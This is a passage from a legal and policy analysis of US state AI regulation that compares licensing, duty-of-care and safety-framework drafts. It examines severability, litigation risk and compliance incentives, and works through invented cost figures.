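| Vagueness | Depends on the standard for approval | Fairly low, since courts have long applied "reasonable care" | Low, since the developer writes the details |
| Conflict with federal law | High if a federal agency clears the same models | High if Congress passes its own duty of care | High if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act |
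| Agency power | High unless the statute sets the standard | Low, because courts apply the duty | Low unless an agency adds requirements |

The duty of care looks the most likely to survive under current law, because it mainly regulates what developers do rather than what they say. But it does not specify how much testing is enough, so even if courts upheld it, it could give the head of a safety team little help in asking for a budget. It also works mostly after an accident, when the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. The attorney general could sue earlier, but would need to know what was happening inside the company.

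Under the framework, a developer knows more clearly what it has to produce, and outsiders can check whether it kept its promises. The weakness is that the developer chooses those promises. If the legislature limited publication to facts and let each developer use its own categories, the law would be easier to defend. But the reports would be harder to compare, and a developer could truthfully publish the results of just three easy tests.

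Of the three drafts, only the licence could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it outside the company. That power also makes it the draft courts are most likely to strike down. At least among these three, the drafts that protect better against catastrophe tend to be less likely to survive in court. The pattern is imperfect, because a badly run licensing office might approve almost everything, while a duty of care backed by large penalties might frighten a developer into serious testing.

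### What severability can and cannot save

A severability clause is meant to keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. Courts treat it as strong evidence of what the legislature wanted, but it does not bind them. California courts ask whether the invalid part can be removed without disrupting the wording of the rest, whether the rest still works, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest on its own.

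Companies that must report their own emissions under SB 253 are waiting for the trial court to decide whether the duty to report suppliers' emissions is severable, a question the appeals court left open. If it isn't, Morrison Foerster expects California to lose the power to enforce any of SB 253, including the duties that the appeals court has just allowed. The opinion estimates that this would affect 1,971 companies.

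Courts may take years to decide which parts of a law can be severed. In the case over California's children's design code, the Ninth Circuit asked the trial court in 2024 whether the rest of the law could stand without the duty to write reports on how a service might harm children. The trial judge blocked the law again the next March, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), and the Ninth Circuit narrowed that order a year later.

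Some provisions are too closely connected for a severability clause to separate. If an AI law requires a developer to publish a framework and follow "the published framework", a court that strikes down the publication duty leaves no framework for the developer to follow or for an auditor to check compliance against. The drafter can avoid this by putting the duties to adopt a written framework, follow it and publish it in three separate sections. If a court then blocked the publication duty, the developer would still have to follow its framework, and an auditor could still check whether it did.

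A fallback clause goes further by setting out what replaces a duty that a court blocks. For example, a developer that no longer had to publish its framework might have to send it to the attorney general in confidence, so the regulator would still see it even though the public couldn't. Under *Stolfi*, the confidential requirement would also probably be easier to defend.

Neither clause can save a law if the problem lies in a definition that every section uses. If a court finds the term "covered model" too vague to enforce, every duty that depends on it fails. The clauses also do not help if a federal statute overrides all the state's AI duties at once. A replacement duty must itself be valid, and if it begins only when a court rules, firms may have no time to prepare for it. Applying both the original and replacement duties from the start is usually better.

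### When more legal risk is worth taking

A legislature that passes only laws that are almost certain to survive in court may give up most of the benefit. Suppose a licence would prevent an average of $100 million in harm a year and a framework would prevent $20 million. The licence has a 40% chance of surviving a lawsuit, and a court blocks it while the case is pending. The framework has a 90% chance and stays in force during the case. The figures below are the average harm each law would prevent over five years, ignoring compliance costs.

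| Law | If the lawsuit lasts two years | If it lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Licence only | $120 million | $80 million |
| Framework only | $94 million | $96 million |
| Both, as separate duties | $192 million | $162 million |

The licence is worth more than the framework if courts rule quickly, even though it will probably be struck down, but less if they rule slowly. Passing both is better than passing either alone at both speeds, assuming that whether one survives in court is unrelated to whether the other does, and that the framework adds nothing once the licence applies. The calculation favours putting the legally riskier rule in a separate section, with a more modest duty already in force beside it.

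States have other reasons to take some legal risk. The law on AI and speech is unsettled, and courts will not clarify what states may do if states never pass laws that might be struck down. The evidence of danger may also improve while a case is pending, so a licensing requirement that looked excessive when it passed might look reasonable by trial.

But a bad loss in one state can weaken other states' laws, as Simpson warns in *xAI v. Bonta* about the AB 2013 case. If a state lost a licensing case because a court held that releasing model weights is fully protected speech, other states' more modest duties would also be harder to defend. Passing both duties would then be worth less than the table suggests.

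A state could limit that danger by at first requiring a licence only for models whose test results show that they would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Mark and Scher's precedent is strongest for that risk. The state could leave loss-of-control risks to the framework until the state had better evidence to put before a judge.

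## Keeping firms investing while a rule is in court

Even a well-drafted licence or framework could spend two or three years in court, and firms would have to decide during that time whether to build what it requires. Legislators can influence that decision through deadlines, penalties and the way they treat firms that prepare early. Under the earlier formula, a firm should build now if it puts the rule's chance of survival at

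(K − S) / (R + L − S)

or more. K is the cost of building now, R the cost of building in a rush after the ruling, L the cost of being unprepared, and S what the work is still worth if the rule falls. The lower the threshold, the more firms build early.

The table below uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. It starts from a firm with K = 10, R = 14, L = 2 and S = 4.

| Design choice | What changes | Build now if the chance of survival is at least |
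|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50% |
| Enough time after the ruling to build at the normal price | R falls to 10, L to 0 | 100% |
| About half as much time | R falls to 12, L to 1 | 67% |
| A chance for every firm to fix violations without penalty | L falls to 0 | 60% |
| A credit for early compliance | The firm gains 3 if the rule survives | 40% |
| Accepting the same work under another law | S rises to 8 | 25% |

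### How long a runway

In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce said it preferred that Colorado's duties start at least twelve months after the final rules. Otherwise, Crenshaw wrote, the state could grant a grace period or phase in the duties. The attorney general's office had promised only, in its cover letter, to focus on the worst violations at first.

In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* had asked for either a grace period or a clear statement that the office would use its discretion. By October, the Chamber wanted the promise written into the rules. It was right, because a promise left out of the rules favours firms willing to gamble. A cautious firm in the table ignores the cover letter, keeps L at 2 and builds if it gives the law a 50% chance. A bolder firm assumes that nobody will penalise it, sets L at zero and waits unless it gives the law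 at least a 60% chance.

It is unclear whether the attorney general could move the 1 January 2027 start date, and Crenshaw asked the office to say so on the record if it could not. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) describes the date as depending on the office finishing its rules by then, but the Colorado Attorney General's website gives it without any condition. A legislature can avoid such doubt by starting each duty a fixed number of months after the final rules that explain it.

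But giving firms a long time to comply after the ruling can remove the reason to build early. If a firm can still build at the normal price then and faces no penalty in the meantime, R equals K and L is zero. The top and bottom of the formula are equal, so the threshold is 100%. Even a firm that is certain the rule will survive gains nothing by starting early.

The Chamber wanted firms to have twelve months from the final rules, not from the court's ruling, but in Colorado the two periods would probably overlap. In the hypothetical timetable above, the state adopts its rules in mid-December 2026 and the court decides on the injunction the following April. With the Chamber's twelve months, the duties in the rules would start in December 2027, so firms could wait for the ruling and still have eight months to prepare.

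The drawback of a short runway is rushed, poor work. Suppose a law survives, and half of 100 firms had expected this and built good programmes. The other half rush out programmes that protect people half as well, so the law starts with the equivalent of 75 good programmes. If all 100 firms instead had a year to comply after the ruling, there would be no programmes in the first year and 100 good ones from then on. The long runway would provide more total protection only after four years, and only if the firms that rushed never improved their programmes. If they fixed them within a year, the short runway would always be better.

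Firms need time to comply after the final rules are issued, because they cannot build to a specification that does not exist. A lawsuit alone is a much weaker reason to give them more time. A statute could start the compliance period when the final rules are issued and set in advance a restart period, say 60 days, for any duty that a court suspends and then revives. A firm that had kept its staff and logs could meet that deadline, but one that had done nothing would struggle. A fixed period would also make firms less likely to count on repeated extensions, as small companies could with the ownership rule.

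### Credit for early compliance

A legislature can also reward firms that build before the ruling. Suppose it gives them a safe harbour worth C if the rule survives. Building now then costs K − (1 − p)S − pC on average, and waiting still costs p(R + L), so the firm should build if

p ≥ (K − S) / (R + L + C − S).

With a C of 3, the threshold falls from 50% to 40%.

The credit works badly for a law that firms expect to be struck down, because it is then worth nothing. This firm would need a credit of $8 million to build if the law had a 30% chance of surviving. At 20% it would need $18 million, well above the cost of the programme. Raising the residual value is more effective for such a law, since the firm keeps that value even if the law is struck down. Adding $2 million to S lowers the threshold to 40%, the same effect as $3 million of credit.

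Finding a reward valuable enough to keep firms investing is harder. Fines under the frontier laws are small for a large developer, so a credit against them would be a weak incentive on its own. Protection from private lawsuits could be worth far more, but it would leave people harmed by the company's systems less able to recover damages. A compromise would be to treat early compliance as evidence of reasonable care that an injured person could still rebut.

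The credit also has to survive if the legislature later repeals it. Colorado's rewrite removed the 2024 law's presumption of reasonable care before any firm could use it. A better clause would state that a firm keeps the credit for work it did while the credit was in force. It should also require dated test results and logs, because a firm could write a policy document just before the ruling.

### Stages and second chances

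Illinois's frontier law takes effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the duties on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers start a year before those on frameworks and audits. The California State Assembly's analysis of a 2025 draft of SB 53, which still contained yearly audits, gives a good reason for such a delay, which is that the new AI auditing industry needed time to grow. If every developer needs an auditor at once, K and R both rise.

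Stages can also separate work that firms will do anyway from work they will put off. Suppose the $10 million programme has two halves. Each costs $5 million now or $7 million in a rush, and each carries $1 million of exposure. One half is test tools and logs that would keep $4 million of their value if the law fell. The other is notices and forms that only one state wants. The firm should build the tools and logs now if it thinks the law has at least a 25% chance of surviving, but it should prepare the notices and forms now only if it puts that chance at 62.5% or more. A legislature that expects a lawsuit could start the testing and logging duties at once and delay the rest until a court has probably ruled. Most firms would then have the slower testing and logging work under way, and few would waste money on forms.

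The Chamber suggested a different order, with the most important duties first, and gave human review of decisions as its example. That order would help rejected applicants soonest, but firms are most likely to postpone a review process built for one state. A state could divide this duty too, and require trained reviewers before it requires the software that routes appeals to them. Some employers could use the same reviewers in California, where a business can generally offer a human appeal instead of letting people opt out of automated decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

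The drawback of stages is that each later date gives opponents another chance to have it moved, as Colorado's experience suggests.

Colorado's notice-and-cure period gives firms 60 days after a warning to fix a violation and avoid a penalty, but it expires three years after the law takes effect, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). If a violation comes to light during an enforcement action, a court may also lower the penalty if the firm fixes the violation within 60 days of written notice, according to IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Enforcement Liability and Exceptions*.

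A cure period that every firm can use encourages waiting, because a firm with no compliance programme can ignore the law until a warning letter arrives. Limiting it to firms that had a working programme on the start date would reward early compliance. Colorado partly does this by letting the attorney general skip the warning for knowing violations. Crenshaw wanted the rules to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. That definition is still compatible with early investment, because a firm that has built nothing has a systemic failure and would struggle to present it as an isolated error.

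### Counting work done for another law

Raising S lowered the threshold in the table the most. One way to raise it is a recognition clause, which treats compliance with one law as compliance with another. Under SB 53, in the copy on Counsel Stack, a developer can tell California's Office of Emergency Services that it will follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document. The state then deems the developer compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

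The clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while Illinois's also covers catastrophic-risk assessments and outside audits. A developer that chooses the federal standard in Illinois and then fails to meet it also violates the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that a state agency must list the federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The audit part of the clause has little practical effect so far, because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other law requiring audits of frontier developers. Still, it gives developers some assurance that they won't have to run two separate programmes later.

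When a state recognizes a federal standard, a federal reversal can also carry over to state law, as it did when New York tied its ownership-reporting law to the federal rule. Illinois's equivalence test guards against this only if the agency promptly removes a weakened federal standard from its list. The statute could make the removal automatic and give developers a few months to return to meeting the state's own requirements.

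A separate Illinois bill, not the one that became law, would have deemed a developer compliant if it had a substantially similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. A developer selling in Europe could then have used one compliance programme for both Illinois and the EU, and Congress could not have preempted the EU requirements. However, Illinois would have been relying on a standard that officials in Brussels could weaken or postpone.

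Common formats also raise S, but by less. Wilson Sonsini points out that only Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form. Doing so is a small job for an AI company, but many such differences create work that has no use in another state.

Auditors are a bigger problem. On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent AI verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered audits after that. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports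 that Connecticut and Virginia already had frameworks for independent verification. If each state accepted only the auditors on its own list, any shortage of auditors would get worse and R would rise. States could keep their registries and still accept one another's auditors.

A disclosure rule is sometimes weaker when it uses the same format as existing law. Colorado's draft rules would make firms name each source of the personal data behind a decision. Crenshaw asked the state to accept categories of source instead, in line with its existing privacy law. This would be cheaper, but an applicant who learns only that an employer used "public records" would not know which office to ask for a correction.

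### Penalties for what a firm did under an injunction

A firm that stops complying under an injunction may still be penalized for that period if a higher court later lifts the injunction. This issue arose in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), a U.S. Supreme Court case. MITE wanted to buy the shares of an Illinois company but had not registered its offer with the state, as an Illinois takeover law required. It obtained a preliminary injunction against the responsible official and published its offer three days later. The official intended to seek penalties for that offer if the injunction were lifted. The Court held the Illinois law unconstitutional, so it did not have to decide whether he could seek them.

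Justices Stevens and Marshall disagreed about whether a preliminary injunction still protects the winning party's earlier conduct after the injunction ends. Stevens thought that it only stops officials from acting for a time, and that no federal judge can excuse anyone from a valid state law. Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, would have presumed that an injunction permanently protects whatever the winning party does while it lasts, unless the order says otherwise. He wrote that firms would take "little solace from temporary immunity" and might not dare to challenge a doubtful law without lasting protection.

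*The Enduring Protection of Prospective Relief* (Yeomans, 2023) argued for Marshall's side while the question was still open. The best precedent is *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), in which a laundry company faced fines of $500 a day for charging more than the state allowed. The Supreme Court told the trial judge to bar any penalties that built up during the lawsuit, even if the price limits proved lawful, as long as the company had reasonable grounds to contest them. Yeomans adds that courts hear such challenges because the fear of punishment stops people from exercising their rights, so an injunction that left the fear in place would not cure the harm. Since the argument concerns constitutionally protected conduct, it fits a duty to publish a safety framework better than a duty to run tests.

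Some officials prefer the opposite rule. Jonathan Mitchell, a lawyer, argued in 2018 that a state can get people to comply with a blocked law by threatening to punish them, once the injunction ends, for violations committed while it was in force. Texas's 2021 abortion law, which Mitchell is reported to have written, bars defendants from relying on a court decision that another court has since overruled.

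Mitchell's approach would make firms invest more. Suppose our firm went a year without a programme while an injunction was in force, and would owe an extra $4 million for that year. If the state could collect it later, L would be 6 instead of 2 and the threshold would fall from 50% to 37.5%. But the state would be punishing the firm for relying on a judge's order, and the injunction would give much less protection to a firm whose rights the law did violate.

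A legislature does not have to wait for the Supreme Court, because it can give up its own penalties. An AI statute might provide:

"No penalty applies to a breach that occurs while a court order bars enforcement against the developer. Within 60 days after the order ends, the developer shall test each covered model it still offers and report the results."

The second sentence gives the firm some reason to keep investing without penalizing it for past conduct. A developer that had kept its team and logs could catch up cheaply, while one that had dropped them would have to rebuild in 60 days. If that raised R from 14 to 16, the threshold would be about 43%.

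The clause should also deal with private lawsuits. Stevens noted that MITE's injunction did not bind others who could enforce the takeover law. WilmerHale reports that California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, lets a child sue the operator of a companion chatbot that harms the child by breaking the law's rules. An injunction against the attorney general alone would leave the operator exposed to those suits. A legislature could reasonably forgive penalties for the period of an injunction and still let injured people claim compensation. Colorado settled the question of state enforcement by agreement in the April order.

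### Sandboxes and the uses of uncertainty

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that regulators should not try to remove all legal doubt, because they need some of it to learn. The EU AI Act requires human oversight, for instance, but nobody can say in advance what adequate oversight means for every product. Firms have to try things, and officials and standards bodies have to see the results before they can write a sensible standard. If they set the details too early, they may get them wrong.

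Firms can do this in a regulatory sandbox, where they develop a system under a regulator's supervision. Suppose a small company is building software to screen job applicants. It proposes a way to test for fairness, the regulator responds, and they revise the method until both accept it. They then write a joint exit report that other firms and authorities can learn from. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues favour using sandboxes to explore what a rule should mean while the law is unsettled, and later using them mainly to confirm compliance.

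The argument is plausible, though it rests mostly on theory and workshops. In one workshop on human oversight, participants found the vague wording a problem but valued that it left room for different views. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also acknowledge surveys in which uncertainty made firms hesitate to invest.

They defend doubt about what a duty means, whereas a lawsuit creates doubt about whether the duty will exist. In their account, learning begins when a binding law puts pressure on firms. If a court removes that pressure, firms stop experimenting and regulators have less to learn from. A legislature can therefore accept their argument and leave technical details open, while making the duty itself as secure as it can.

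A sandbox could stay open to volunteers during an injunction, because an order against enforcement would not necessarily stop officials from giving advice. If other states accepted the exit report, a firm's work in the sandbox would keep more of its value. But firms already have weak incentives to join, and a firm suing the state is unlikely to invite its officials in. Sandboxes also need skilled staff, and Colorado has budgeted very little for them.

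### Frontier developers and small deployers

Frontier developers need less time than most firms to comply with a rule, and they have more uses for the compliance work. Large developers already test their models, and many sell in Europe, so recognition clauses and shared auditors should keep much of their spending useful whatever happens to one state's law. They can manage a short restart period after an injunction ends, and a duty to catch up on untested models would discourage them from dismissing their evaluators. Audits should still start later than the other duties because there are not yet enough auditors. Giving developers a full year to build compliance programs after each ruling would be a poor choice, because a gap in testing for catastrophic risk could do great damage and they have the means to avoid it.

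A small employer in Denver that buys a hiring tool has few of these advantages. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's law covers non-profits and has no exemption for small organisations. California's rules reach only businesses that have more than about $28 million in revenue, handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The Denver employer is therefore unlikely to need its notices and appeals process anywhere else. Suppose they cost $8,000 now or $10,000 in a rush, and the expected penalty for being late is $200. The threshold is about 78%, so the employer will probably wait whatever the state does to encourage early compliance.

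A long lead time and a generous cure period would discourage little early investment by firms like this one, because they would have invested little early anyway. Free templates would help more. If they cut the cost of complying to $2,000 now or $2,500 in a rush, the threshold barely changes, to about 74%, but the employer can comply quickly and properly once the court has ruled.

The slow work of building notices, explanations and appeals is better left to the vendor that sells the tool, which can do it once and spread the cost over thousands of customers, many of them outside Colorado. A state could require the vendor to include these functions from the day the law takes effect and give the vendor's smallest customers another year to start using them.
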